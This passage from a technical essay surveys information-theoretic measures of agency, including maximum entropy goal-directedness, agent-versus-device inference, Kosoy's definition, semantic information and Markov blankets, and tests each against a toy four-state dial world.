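In one experiment, the agent scored 2.4 nats for the actual reward when it acted at random 10% of the time, and 0.003 nats at 70%. When a neural network searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent, the scores rose to 26.1 and 0.10 nats. Even at 10%, another goal predicted the agent far better than the goal it was built to pursue. This is probably because the policies in step 2 make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while this agent was as likely to act at random beside the cliff as anywhere else. MEG therefore depends on assumptions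 about how agents make mistakes as well as about their goals.

The other experiment enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured optimal policies.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the actual reward (nats) | Score for the best utility function found (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that goal-directedness towards the actual reward falls as the task gets easier, because success is then weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. The score falls as the number of goal squares increases from one to three, which supports this, but it rises slightly at four. The best utility function found keeps a high score because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, as if only those were rewarded. With one goal square, this score is lower than the score for the actual reward, which suggests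 that the search missed a better utility function. They acknowledge that their search guarantees only a lower bound.

### Goals that fit any behaviour

The stopped machine scores 0 for every goal about the final position of the dial. But someone could claim that its goal is to keep the lever at 0. In that case A = 0 is always the only correct action, and the machine scores the full 2 bits.

A trivial goal of this kind exists for every deterministic system. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove this by imagining an environment in which the system can no longer succeed if it ever does anything other than what it actually does, so its actual behaviour is the only optimal one. Random behaviour can't be uniquely optimal, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies that would each do just as well. Systems with limited capacity are an exception.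 For example, a driver who can't remember which exits she has passed may do best by choosing at random. McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework doesn't identify which goals are useful for explaining a system, and they doubt that it would often help to say that an agent believes it must act exactly as it does.

MacDermott and colleagues agree that any measure of goal-directedness needs a safeguard against trivial goals. Their safeguard is to choose target variables that exclude the system's own actions. For this reason, they say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it produces would not be very insightful.

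Even a goal that excludes actions can give the stopped machine 2 bits. One example is "the dial should stop where it started", which is about X and Y only. If any goal about X and Y is allowed, all 256 fixed rules for turning the dial score 2 bits, and MEG becomes 2 − H(A|X). It then measures only how predictable a system is, which is the opposite of treating agency as unpredictability.

One could also exclude X and allow only goals about Y, but then a controller that receives a different target each round would score 0 even though it always brings the dial to the target, because its final positions are evenly spread over the dial. MacDermott and colleagues say that for such a system, the target variables must include the instruction. Someone therefore has to decide which inputs are instructions and which are merely circumstances, since the formula doesn't determine this.

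A system can also succeed by accident. If the dial always started at 0, the stopped machine would score 2 bits for Y = 0, because doing nothing would always be the only correct action. Moving the dial would show that the machine does not respond to it. MacDermott and colleagues recognise that their score depends on the situations a system meets, and suggest that interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones. Kenton and colleagues had earlier proposed a definition under which an agent must adapt when someone changes how its surroundings work.

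### Agents or devices

MEG compares a goal with random choice, but Dennett's question was whether the intentional stance does better than a physical explanation. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make a comparison closer to his. They treat a system either as a "device", which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, or as an "agent", which pursues a goal. Each kind of explanation starts with a probability of 1/2, and Bayes' rule updates these probabilities according to how well each predicts the behaviour:

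P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

The test used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanation was a mixture of rules that based each move on the previous move and on whatever was directly in front of the triangle. The agent explanation was a mixture of four goals, one for each balloon, and allowed for mistakes. The table gives the negative logarithm, in nats, of the probability that each explanation assigned to the triangle's path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

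| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turning whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

On the straight path to the magenta balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The inefficient path to the blue balloon also counted as an agent's. The path that changed direction counted as an agent's only because Orseau and colleagues allowed an agent to change goals. Without this, its agent score was 92.1, worse than its device score. The random path had an 8% probability of coming from an agent, but neither the agent nor the device explanation fitted it well. Guessing all four directions with equal probability would have scored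 better, at 138.6 nats.

Suppose a device in the four-state world follows one of 256 fixed rules, all equally likely, and an agent perfectly pursues one of four equally likely goals, Y = 0 to Y = 3. After an observer has seen the regulator respond to every starting position, only one rule and one goal still fit. That rule had a probability of 1/256 among devices and that goal had a probability of 1/4 among agents, so the odds are 64 to 1 in favour of an agent. The odds are the same for the mis-set regulator, but the stopped machine is certainly a device. The die fits neither description unless the descriptions allow for mistakes.

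These odds depend on the list of devices. If the list contained only the four rules A = k − X modulo 4, the regulator would be equally likely to be an agent or a device. Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat a borderline case of this kind, because "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the setting".

One could avoid relying on a hand-picked list by considering every possible program and giving shorter ones more weight. But a device program can contain a general method for pursuing goals and add a particular goal, so the extra length of this method limits how far the agent explanation can outperform the device explanation. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run, but warn that everything might then look like an agent, because the agent explanation isn't penalised for the time it spends planning.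 They propose offsetting this with a heavier penalty on the length of the utility function.

### Success and program length

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a definition that builds the comparison with program length into the measure itself. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g bits if there is a utility function U and a set of beliefs such that every program that does at least as well has a length of at least

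g + K(U) + D

K(U) is the length of the shortest program for the utility function. D is the divergence of the beliefs from a standard prior that gives more weight to simpler worlds. A high score means the goal and beliefs are simple, but any program that does as well as the system must be much longer. With the goal and beliefs fixed, the score is essentially bits of optimisation applied to programs, with shorter programs treated as more likely.

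Kosoy's definition deals with trivial goals without excluding any variables. The goal "do exactly what this system does" has to include a description of everything the system does, so it is about as long as the system's own program, and g is close to 0. One reader objected that every policy has a reward function of this kind that is only slightly longer than the policy. Kosoy replied that this is why the definition rules out such functions, and that an intelligent policy must have some other goal far simpler than the policy.

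Chess shows why computing time matters. The rules and the goal of winning are short, but so is a program that searches every possible continuation, so a perfect player would score almost nothing if only program length counted. That program could never finish in practice. Another version of Kosoy's definition therefore counts a program's time and memory use as well as its length, and a strong player that decides quickly could then score highly. The definition is hard to apply because no general method can find the shortest program for a task. In the four-state world, every rule is so short that the choice of programming language would affect the scores more than any difference between the systems.

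### Thermostats and lookup tables

A good thermostat that decides every minute whether to heat, with only one correct choice each time, scores 1 bit a minute on MEG, or 1,440 bits a day. A chess player who makes 40 moves in a game, with 30 legal options each time, can't score more than about 196 bits. MEG can be higher in larger decision problems because, as MacDermott and colleagues explain, these offer more opportunities to see evidence of a goal. This makes sense if MEG measures evidence, but it is a reason not to read MEG as an amount of agency, because watching a thermostat for longer makes an observer more certain of what it does without making it more of an agent.

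Dividing by the number of decisions would reduce the thermostat's score to 1 bit, the same as for a person who operated the heating equally well by hand. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a way to tell the two apart, which it calls the unity condition. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and probably no single chemical explanation covers them all. The goal of finding food does, so attributing it to the animal adds something. By this standard the thermostat is a poor candidate for having a goal, because the same simple mechanism explains every switch. The person is a better one, because they might also open a window or fetch a blanket.

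Suppose a lookup table lists the move that a chess program would make after every possible sequence of moves. The table and the program behave identically, so MEG gives them the same score, even though only the program plans ahead. *Agents and Devices* and Kosoy's definition can't distinguish them either.

Anyone who accepts Dennett's approach can reply that we shouldn't distinguish a system that represents a goal from one that only behaves as if it has one, since the same goal predicts both. Orseau and colleagues give the realistic example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It contains a neural network that plays well even without searching ahead, just by responding to each position. A mechanical description of the network would require a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. Critics who think that an agent must represent its goal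 will still want to examine the network's internal workings.

Biehl and Virgo, in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), check whether one can consistently interpret a system's internal states as beliefs about hidden facts, and its actions as the best way to pursue a goal given those beliefs. Their method doesn't compare predictions. MacDermott and colleagues also see advantages in examining mechanisms, and hope to apply MEG to the hidden states of neural networks.

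Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, are sceptical that goals can be found inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the same goal can take too many internal forms to be recognised, though they concede that the classifiers may have been inadequate. Sorting points into two groups is also a very minimal kind of goal.

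### How precisely to describe a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard also make the wider claim that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples are weaker than they look. They argue that if there is no cheese in the maze, wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other, so every mouse would count as pursuing it. MEG does give all these mice the same score, but that score is 0. It also gives 0 to a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns. All the mouse's policies have the same utility, so the only policy in step 2 is random choice, which can't predict the mouse's behaviour any better than the random baseline.

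It is harder to decide how precisely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or simply not to be hungry. MEG tends to favour the narrowest goal that fits. A system that always brings the dial to 0 scores 2 bits for the goal of reaching 0 but only 1 bit for the goal of ringing the bell, even if someone built it to ring the bell. To find out which goal is correct, an experimenter would have to change the situation, for example by replacing the cheese with other food or disconnecting the bell. Such tests could settle many cases, but they can only distinguish between goals that somebody has thought of testing.

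Other agents complicate the measurement further. If two mice race for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. Rajcic and Søgaard report that methods for solving such problems quickly become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows. They mention a proposal by Everitt and colleagues that at least separates willingness from ability, by first measuring what a language model can do and then measuring how fully it uses those abilities for a task.

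Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these scores describe the fit between a system and the model someone uses to study it. MacDermott and colleagues could accept much of this, since they follow Dennett in attributing goals where doing so helps predict behaviour. They also warn that a low score may only mean that nobody measured the right variable. But for anyone who agrees with Barandiaran and colleagues that an agent's norms must be its own, good prediction is not enough. The mis-set regulator scores 2 bits for Y = 1, although no position of the dial is good or bad for the regulator itself.

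## Information a system needs to survive

An observer can find a goal that fits the mis-set regulator perfectly, but the fit doesn't show whether reaching that goal benefits the machine. Shannon's quantities already have this limitation, because they depend on how probable the outcomes are, not on what the outcomes are. One way to address it is to count only the information a system needs to keep existing.

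### Renaming the outcomes

Suppose someone renumbers the outcomes, the dial's positions after each turn, so that 1 becomes 0, 2 becomes 1, and so on, and renumbers the turns in the same way. Then A′ = A − 1 and Y′ = Y − 1, both modulo 4. The law of the dial, Y = X + A, becomes Y′ = X + A′, which has the same form. The mis-set regulator's rule, A = 1 − X, becomes A′ = −X, which is the regulator's rule.

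Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity use only probabilities, and renaming changes none of them. If f gives every outcome a new name of its own, then

H(f(Y)) = H(Y) and I(X;f(Y)) = I(X;Y)

So no formula that uses only these quantities can give the two machines different scores. Goal-directedness and bits of optimisation could distinguish them only because someone had first specified a desired outcome.

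The same holds when lives are at stake. In a hypothetical case, two diseases are equally common, and each of two drugs cures one disease and kills patients who have the other. A doctor always gives the right drug, while a poisoner always gives the wrong one. For both, the choice of drug carries 1 bit of information about the disease, and the result is completely predictable. Swapping the words "cured" and "dead" turns one record of results into the other.

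### Shannon and meaning

Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his measure of information. In 1948 he acknowledged that messages often refer to things, but wrote that "these semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." Weaver explains in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction* that a message full of meaning and one that is pure nonsense can contain the same amount of information. He added that the engineering might still be relevant to meaning.

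Philosophers disagree about how much Shannon's theory leaves out. Fred Dretske held that it describes how much information a signal carries but not what the information is. Daniel Dennett compared it to measuring the volume of a liquid without asking whether it is milk or gasoline.

Others reply that this misreads Shannon's warning, which concerned the messages people send, not the signals that encode them. A telegraph engineer doesn't care what a telegram means, but does care that a single dot stands for the letter E. Communication theorists, including Shannon, routinely write that signals "represent" messages, and one of the theory's main theorems gives the fewest symbols needed to describe a source. On this view, a signal's content is the message it encodes, because engineers designed the sender and receiver to work together to reproduce that message.

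The reply seems right about telegraphs, but it does little to help anyone measure agency. Its defenders accept that mutual information by itself can't distinguish a signal from a mere correlation. A bee's dance and the position of the sun can both inform other bees, though only the dance evolved to do so. A faulty receiver that prints B for every A, C for every B, and so on preserves all the mutual information but gets every letter wrong. Engineers detect the fault by counting errors, which requires knowing what the receiver was supposed to print. A system's purpose comes from its designer or from natural selection.

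### Scrambling what a system knows

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define semantic information as the part of syntactic information, or ordinary correlation, that is causally necessary for a system to maintain its own existence. They use self-maintenance as the system's purpose because nobody has to assign it. They reject utility functions because these make information meaningful to the scientist who wrote the function, not to the system. They also reject the theory that meaning comes from natural selection. Under that theory, a small black spot in a frog's view refers to a fly because snapping at such spots fed the frog's ancestors, but this can't account for meaning in synthetic organisms or anything else without an evolutionary past.

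The definition requires a **viability function** V, which expresses the degree to which a system still exists at a given time. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative entropy of the system's state as V. Only a tiny share of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium, so a bacterium whose state is very uncertain is probably no longer alive. For example, if 2¹⁰ of a system's 2¹⁰⁰ possible states are viable and its entropy is 55 bits, the probability that it is in a viable state can't be much more than 1/2.

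The next step is an intervention. Let S be the system's state at the start and E the state of its environment. One breaks the correlation between them by pairing each system with an environment drawn at random from the same population, lets events run their course, and compares the results:

value of information = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

This shows whether the correlation matters but not how much of it does. An animal might have 1 bit of information about which of two places holds food, and 1,000 bits about things that make no difference to its survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore also scramble the correlation partially, using functions φ that merge some states of the environment so that the system can no longer respond to the difference between them. The amount of semantic information is whatever remains after the most drastic merging that does no damage:

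semantic information = min I(S;φ(E)), taken over all φ that leave V unchanged

For the animal, this is 1 bit. A second version scrambles the information a system picks up over time instead of the information it starts with.

Three examples show what the measure is meant to exclude. If someone swapped rocks between fields, the rocks would be no more likely to crumble within a year, so information about their surroundings has very little value for them. A hurricane is a better test because it needs a constant supply of energy from warm water, but hurricanes moved to other stretches of warm ocean would be in much the same condition an hour later. By contrast, a bird that has hidden food for the winter would be more likely to die if it were moved to a random forest, because it couldn't find its stores.

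The hurricane's low score depends on which systems swap surroundings. If the population consisted of hurricanes over warm seas and snowstorms over cold land, the swap would destroy many of the storms. The lost correlation would then count as valuable, although no storm had done anything to obtain it.

### Food seekers and food avoiders

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulated an agent in a row of five places. It starts in the middle and knows exactly where the food is, which takes log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. It can eat from a neighbouring place, so it doesn't need to distinguish between the three central ones. Merging those three leaves 1.37 bits of semantic information. After five steps, the information's value is 22.1 bits of entropy avoided.

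They then reversed the agent's behaviour so that it moved away from the food. The amount of semantic information was again 1.37 bits, but its value was −13.7. The amount includes every bit that affects viability, whether it helps or harms the agent, so only the value distinguishes this agent from the original one.

To apply these formulas to the four-state world, we must add the rule that a system survives the round only if Y = 0. This simplifies the original definition by replacing negative entropy with the probability of being in a viable state, an alternative that Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention. When scrambled, each system keeps its usual mix of turns but makes them without regard to X.

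| System | Chance of survival | Chance after scrambling | Value of information | Semantic information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped machine | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Die | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Regulator | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2 |
| Mis-set regulator | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1 |
| Half-random regulator | 5/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0.451 |

The value column ranks the systems as most people probably would. The die gains nothing from its noise, and a coloured lamp would add nothing to any system's score, since the colour doesn't affect survival. The measure therefore avoids both the randomness problem and the influence problem in this example.

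The mis-set regulator has 2 bits of information about X, but only one of them is semantic. If it had only the bit for whether X is even or odd, it would still always stop the dial at 1 or 3 and die every time. The correctly set regulator needs both bits because it has to hit one exact position.

The renaming argument doesn't apply to these scores because the example stipulates that position 0 is special. Negative entropy alone would not single out that position. Measured on the dial's position, it gives both reliable regulators 2 bits, because each keeps the dial in a single place. Kolchinsky and Wolpert recognise that a system can have low entropy and still be outside the viable states. They also point out that a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy, so this measure wouldn't reflect a change from one into the other.

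They give a physical answer in the details of their simulation. They assigned death an internal entropy of 100 bits because there are far more ways of being dead than of being alive. If positions 1 to 3 of the dial stood for death in this sense, the mis-set regulator would have an entropy of 100 bits and the regulator 0. Scrambling would bring both to 77 bits, so the value would be −23 bits for the mis-set regulator and 77 bits for the regulator. Renaming the positions would no longer make the machines alike, because the positions would not all have the same number of underlying states.

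This improves on a target chosen by an observer, but someone still has to choose the viability function, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert concede. They argue that viability is less arbitrary than utility because it applies to any physical system, because almost any goal requires an agent to last long enough to pursue it, and because one might in principle derive it from the system's dynamics.

### A forager with a faulty sensor

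The first application to a standard ecological model came five years later. In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) simulated a forager that travels across a plane at constant speed, burning fuel. It detects food within a distance R, turns towards it, and collects any that comes within a shorter distance r. They defined viability as the forager's expected lifetime.

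The researchers scrambled the forager's information by making its sensor less accurate. With noise η, the direction it takes can be wrong by up to η × 180 degrees on either side, and each detection gives it log₂ (1/η) bits about the direction of the food. This amount falls from unlimited bits with a perfect sensor to zero at η = 1. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels.

Lifetimes barely changed at first. They fell steeply once the noise passed a critical level, which follows from simple geometry. A forager heading slightly to one side of its food still collects it if it passes within r, so the first misses occur at

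η = (1/π) sin⁻¹ (r/R)

With r = 1 and R = 4, as in the simulations, this is about 0.08, or an error of 14.5 degrees. The forager therefore needs about 3.6 bits per detection, and greater accuracy has almost no benefit. Sowinski and colleagues call this point the semantic threshold. The threshold stayed the same when they changed the forager's speed or had it search by random walks instead of straight lines. They also measured viability per bit, the extra lifetime from a little more information, and found that it peaks near the threshold.

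A less accurate forager takes slightly longer routes to its food, so any loss of accuracy shortens its life a little. On a strict reading of the 2018 definition, every one of its unlimited bits would therefore be semantic. The threshold is a sensible replacement, but it depends on deciding that some losses are too small to count.

The model also shows that the score depends heavily on the surroundings. Even a forager with a useless sensor runs into some food. At the speed of 20 used in the main simulations, the researchers' formula implies that this food extends its life from 0.5 to about 0.83 of the time a full tank would last. Where food is plentiful enough for its speed, it can live almost indefinitely. Its information would then have almost no value for survival, even if it had a perfect sensor and pursued food as keenly as before. But an animal doesn't obviously lose its agency when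 food becomes easy to find.

Other researchers have since extended the approach. *Semantic Information in MC* (2024) adapts it to bacteria that follow chemical gradients, and *Exo-Daisy World* (2024) applies it to Gaia theory, which concerns how life and its planet regulate each other. *The Physics of Life* (2025) describes a proposed experiment in a flow reactor. *Causal Leverage Density* (2024) gives viability no special role and instead counts information as semantic if it has causal power over a system's future. This makes the measure more general, but it seems to bring back the influence problem, because information can also affect the future of a coloured lamp.

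### When agents don't serve their own survival

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that the more semantic information a system has, the more it counts as an autonomous agent, but they leave open which of their measures to use. The choice matters when an agent sacrifices its life. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. Its information about the intruder shortens its life, so the value of that information is negative, as it was for the agent that avoided food. If we treat the colony as the system instead, the value is positive, because the sting helps the colony survive.

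This is less convincing for a person who drowns while trying to save a stranger. The attempt may not have served the survival of any larger system, and the rescuer knew where the danger was. Kolchinsky and Wolpert interpret negative value as a sign that a system misrepresents the world or takes the wrong actions given what it knows. That fits a bacterium that swims away from food, but not the rescuer, whose act is a very clear case of agency. Using the amount of information instead of its value would credit the rescuer with agency, but it would also credit the mis-set regulator. Under either version, choosing a novel or solving a chess problem doesn't count as agency unless the choice happens to affect how long the person lives.

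A thermostat lasts about as long whether or not it responds to the temperature, so its information has no value for its survival. Many people will welcome that result, but engineers want to know how much information a device uses to do its job. The laboratory-made cells in *A Role for Bottom-Up Synthetic Cells in the Internet of Bio-Nano Things?* are not alive, so the paper bases its measure on their success at a preset task, such as releasing a toxin when they detect signals from cancer cells. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) likewise widens the definition to information that a system needs to achieve its goal or maintain its existence. Both changes are practical, but they rely on a goal supplied by an observer, which the original definition was meant to avoid.

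*What does it mean to be an agent?* proposes semantic information as a marker of agency for AI systems as well. A program that answers chemistry questions would be a difficult case, because scrambling its knowledge would make its answers useless but would threaten its existence only if people stopped running it.

### Whose norm is it?

Some tools depend on information to survive, including the steam boiler, which few people would call an agent. Its safety valve opens when a fire outside makes the pressure too high. If the valve opened at random times instead, the boiler would eventually burst. The boiler's information about the fire therefore has a high value, and it may amount to several bits if the fire varies a lot.

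Enactivists see the mind as growing out of the activity by which living things sustain themselves. They hold, as do Barandiaran and colleagues, that a norm must arise from a system's own organisation. A cell's reactions build a membrane, which keeps the reactions going by holding their ingredients together. If either fails, the other soon does too, so there is such a thing as failure for the cell itself. A boiler's safety valve protects the boiler but doesn't build or repair it. Bursting is bad for the boiler's owner, but it is hard to see how it is bad for the boiler.

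Kolchinsky and Wolpert start from the same tradition and accept that self-maintenance is a goal nobody assigns, but their formula measures only whether information helps a system to persist. It deliberately makes no assumptions about the system's parts, which lets it apply to creatures whose workings nobody understands, without a theory of membranes or brains. *Not All Structure and Dynamics Are Equal* defends a similar starting point, arguing that meaning should come from what causally maintains a system, without first requiring the system to have beliefs or make statements.

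They could partly meet the objection. Since their method works with any flow of information, they suggest applying it to exchanges between a system's own parts, which would reveal information involved in internal maintenance. They also distinguish information a system acquires about its surroundings from information the surroundings acquire about it, as when a medical device measures a patient's blood sugar and delivers insulin. This distinction separates an animal that finds its own food from a painting that survives because museum staff monitor the humidity. But it doesn't exclude the boiler, because the valve is part of the boiler.

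*The Natural Philosophy of Economic Information* puts evolution back into the theory. A norm could then come from the history of selection that shaped a system, so the boiler's valve would have no norm unless design counts as a kind of selection. An exact copy of a bacterium, assembled in a laboratory, would also have no norms until it had descendants, which is a problem Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted to avoid.

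The enactivist condition is also hard to express as a number of bits. In the four-state world, the regulator "dies" at positions 1 to 3 only by stipulation. Suppose instead that the dial controlled a supply of spare parts, which arrived only at position 0, and the regulator used them to rebuild itself before it wore out. Position 0 would then matter to the regulator as food matters to a cell. If missing a single delivery were fatal, the regulator's semantic information would still be 2 bits, and the value of that information would still be 3/4.

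## Who sets the boundary and the probabilities

Every score so far, including those for survival, assumes that someone has already separated the system from its surroundings and assigned probabilities to the disturbances. The description of the four-state world included both. Anyone measuring a bacterium or a robot must first choose which variables belong to the system, how finely to tell their states apart, what period to cover, and which probabilities to use. Each choice can change the score even if the system stays the same.

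### Four choices in the four-state world

Suppose the die consists of a generator that produces a random number from 0 to 3 and a motor that turns the dial by that number. If the boundary includes both parts, the die has 2 bits of actual empowerment and no plasticity. If it includes only the motor, the generator is part of the surroundings. The motor responds perfectly to the generator's number, so it has 2 bits of plasticity and no actual empowerment, the same scores as the regulator.

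Resolution matters in a similar way. Suppose a better sensor distinguishes the left and right halves of each position, and a finer lever lets a system select a half. With X known, the system can choose among eight outcomes instead of four, so its capacity rises from 2 bits to 3. If chance decides the half instead, the capacity stays at 2 bits, but the entropy of the regulator's outcome rises from 0 to 1 bit. Bits of optimisation also change if one calculates them by counting outcomes. Splitting only position 0 makes two of the five outcomes good, so the regulator scores log₂(5/2), or 1.32 bits, instead of 2. Using probabilities avoids this because the two halves together still have a probability of 1/4.

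The period can change the score even more. With X known, a single turn has a capacity of 2 bits if the dial's resting position is measured at the end of that round. If it is measured a round later, the capacity is 0, because the next disturbance wipes out the turn's effect. If every resting position over ten rounds is counted, the ten turns together have a capacity of 20 bits.

If the disturbances leave the dial at 0 with probability 1, the regulator never has anything to correct and behaves just like the stopped machine.

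| Score in bits | Regulator, X uniform | Regulator, X always 0 | Stopped machine, X always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the action | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Actual plasticity | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy removed from the dial | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Semantic information | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Potential empowerment, X known | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Goal-directedness for Y = 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In an intermediate case, the dial starts at 0 in nine rounds out of ten and at each of the other positions equally often in the rest, and the regulator's plasticity is 0.63 bits.

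An experimenter can still tell the two machines apart by starting the dial at all four positions equally often. That restores the regulator's 2 bits, but the experimenter has now chosen the probabilities. Four tests cover every starting position of the dial, but nobody has a complete list of the situations a bacterium might meet, so its score would depend on how many of the tests involved sugar and how many involved acid.

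Observers can disagree about the regulator's plasticity even when the machine stays the same. Suppose a computer program generates the disturbances from a secret starting number. Someone who knows the number can predict every X and so calculates a plasticity of 0, while everyone else calculates 2 bits from the same rounds.

Manzotti (2025), in *A Deflationary Account of Information in Terms of Probability*, argues that information is nothing over and above probabilities, rather than a substance that flows through channels or sits in memories. He compares it to a centre of mass, which helps describe a body but has no effects of its own. If he is right, a system doesn't contain bits of agency in the way a battery contains charge. That doesn't make the scores arbitrary. Two engineers who examine the same body will calculate the same centre of mass, but two people who measure the same regulator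 will agree only if they have also made the same four choices.

### Bits from different sensors

Measuring agency in bits was meant to allow comparisons between very different systems. Suppose a bacterium and a robot each have 2 bits of empowerment. Each can bring about the equivalent of four results that it can reliably tell apart, but the bacterium's results might be four concentrations of sugar and the robot's might be four rooms in a building.

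Two systems' scores can also differ only because of their equipment. If a system has a dial with 400 marks, and a lever and sensor precise enough to use them all, its capacity is log₂ 400, or 8.64 bits. If the dial sets a room's heating and four settings (2 bits) are enough for comfort, the extra 6.64 bits make no practical difference.

Observing both systems with the same outside instrument, such as a camera, would make the scores depend on that instrument, and a camera can't detect sugar. Dividing each score by the highest score that the system's own equipment allows would give both dials a 1, but it would also give a 1 to a light switch that always works, so the scale would no longer show that one system can do more than another. Neither method gives a reliable single scale for bacteria, thermostats and people, so comparisons are safest between systems that share their actions, sensors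 and surroundings, as the five systems in the four-state world do.

### Influence under intervention

A common cause can make something appear to have influence it lacks, as in the example of the forecast, the umbrella and the rain. Suppose the four-state world with the stopped machine also contains a pointer that copies the dial's starting position X and affects nothing else. The machine never moves the dial, so X is also the final position, and the pointer shares 2 bits with it. But moving the pointer by hand would not move the dial.

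Tsur and colleagues describe the general case using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causes. If W is the pointer's position and Y is an outcome, P(Y|W = w) is the probability of Y when someone sees the pointer at w. P(Y|do(W = w)) is the probability of Y when someone puts the pointer at w, replacing the mechanism that normally sets it. The two probabilities can differ when W and Y have a common cause.

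In 2008 Ay and Polani proposed a measure of influence that uses the second kind of probability. In the form that *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) gives, it is

information flow from W to Y = Σ p(w) Σ p(y|do(w)) log₂ [p(y|do(w)) / Σ p(w′) p(y|do(w′))]

The first sum runs over the values of W, the second over those of Y, and the sum in the denominator over all values w′ of W. Without the interventions, the formula is ordinary mutual information. For the pointer, p(y|do(w)) is 1/4 for every w, so the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the information flow is 0 bits. Directed information doesn't involve interventions, but Tsur and colleagues show that its conditional probabilities have the same meaning when someone sets the whole input sequence from outside.

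Intervening on one variable isn't always enough to reveal its effect. If only the die's turn is set, the information flow from the turn to the outcome is 0, just as empowerment is 0 when X is unknown, even though the turn moves the dial. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) explains that to isolate a direct influence, one must also set the result's other direct causes, or at least enough of them to block every indirect path. If X is set as well, the information flow from the die's turn is 2 bits. The experimenter still has to know what the other causes are to choose the right variables.

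For the regulator, the information flow is 0 even when someone sets X. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) gives the conditional formula, which weights each action by its probability for the given X, and the regulator has only one action for each X. A researcher could make all four turns equally likely and obtain 2 bits, but this would replace the regulator with the die for the length of the experiment. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) raises the general concern that an intervention disturbs the system, so it is unclear how well the result describes the undisturbed system. The paper proposes a measure that requires no intervention, but doesn't yet extend it to causal networks in general. Interventions therefore correct the mistake about the pointer but don't establish how much influence the regulator has.

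### Looking for the boundary in the statistics

Nobody would have to choose a boundary if the data revealed it. Friston's theory of living things offers a candidate in the Markov blanket, a concept that Pearl introduced in 1988. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables on either side of it independent. In Shannon's terms,

I(inside; outside | blanket) = 0

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) explains Markov blankets with a burglar alarm that responds to movement. A cat in the house makes the alarm more likely to go off. But once someone knows that something moved, learning that it was the cat doesn't change how likely the alarm is. In a diagram where arrows run from causes to effects, a variable's Markov blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and any other direct causes of those effects.

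Friston divides the blanket of a living thing into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. In a 2013 simulation he showed blankets forming in a "primordial soup" of particles that attracted and repelled each other at short range. According to a preprint by Bruineberg and colleagues, Friston recorded which particles affected which others electrochemically, took the eight most densely connected ones as the inside, and traced their causes and effects. The resulting blanket surrounded the eight much as a membrane surrounds a cell.

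Bruineberg and colleagues point out that the boundary Friston appeared to discover depended heavily on his own choices. He counted electrochemical influences but left out the simulation's mechanical forces, without explaining why. Because the forces act only at short range, the particles that interact with a group would be expected to surround it. He also had to choose which particles made up the inside before he could find their blanket, and a different choice would have produced a different blanket.

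The four-state world shows this last problem. Suppose again that a bell rings whenever the dial stops at 0 or 1. If we take the regulator's action as the inside, its blanket is the dial's starting and final positions, and the bell is outside. If we take the bell as the inside, its blanket is the final position alone, and the regulator is outside. The definition fits both choices equally well, so we can't use it to show that the regulator is a better candidate for an agent than the bell.

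A blanket can also include things that are plainly not part of the agent. When a doctor taps a patient below the knee with a hammer, neurons in the spinal cord make the leg kick. A command from the patient's brain can activate the same neurons. The command's blanket includes the other direct causes of whatever the command causes, so it includes the hammer. Treating the blanket as the edge of the patient would therefore make the hammer part of that edge.

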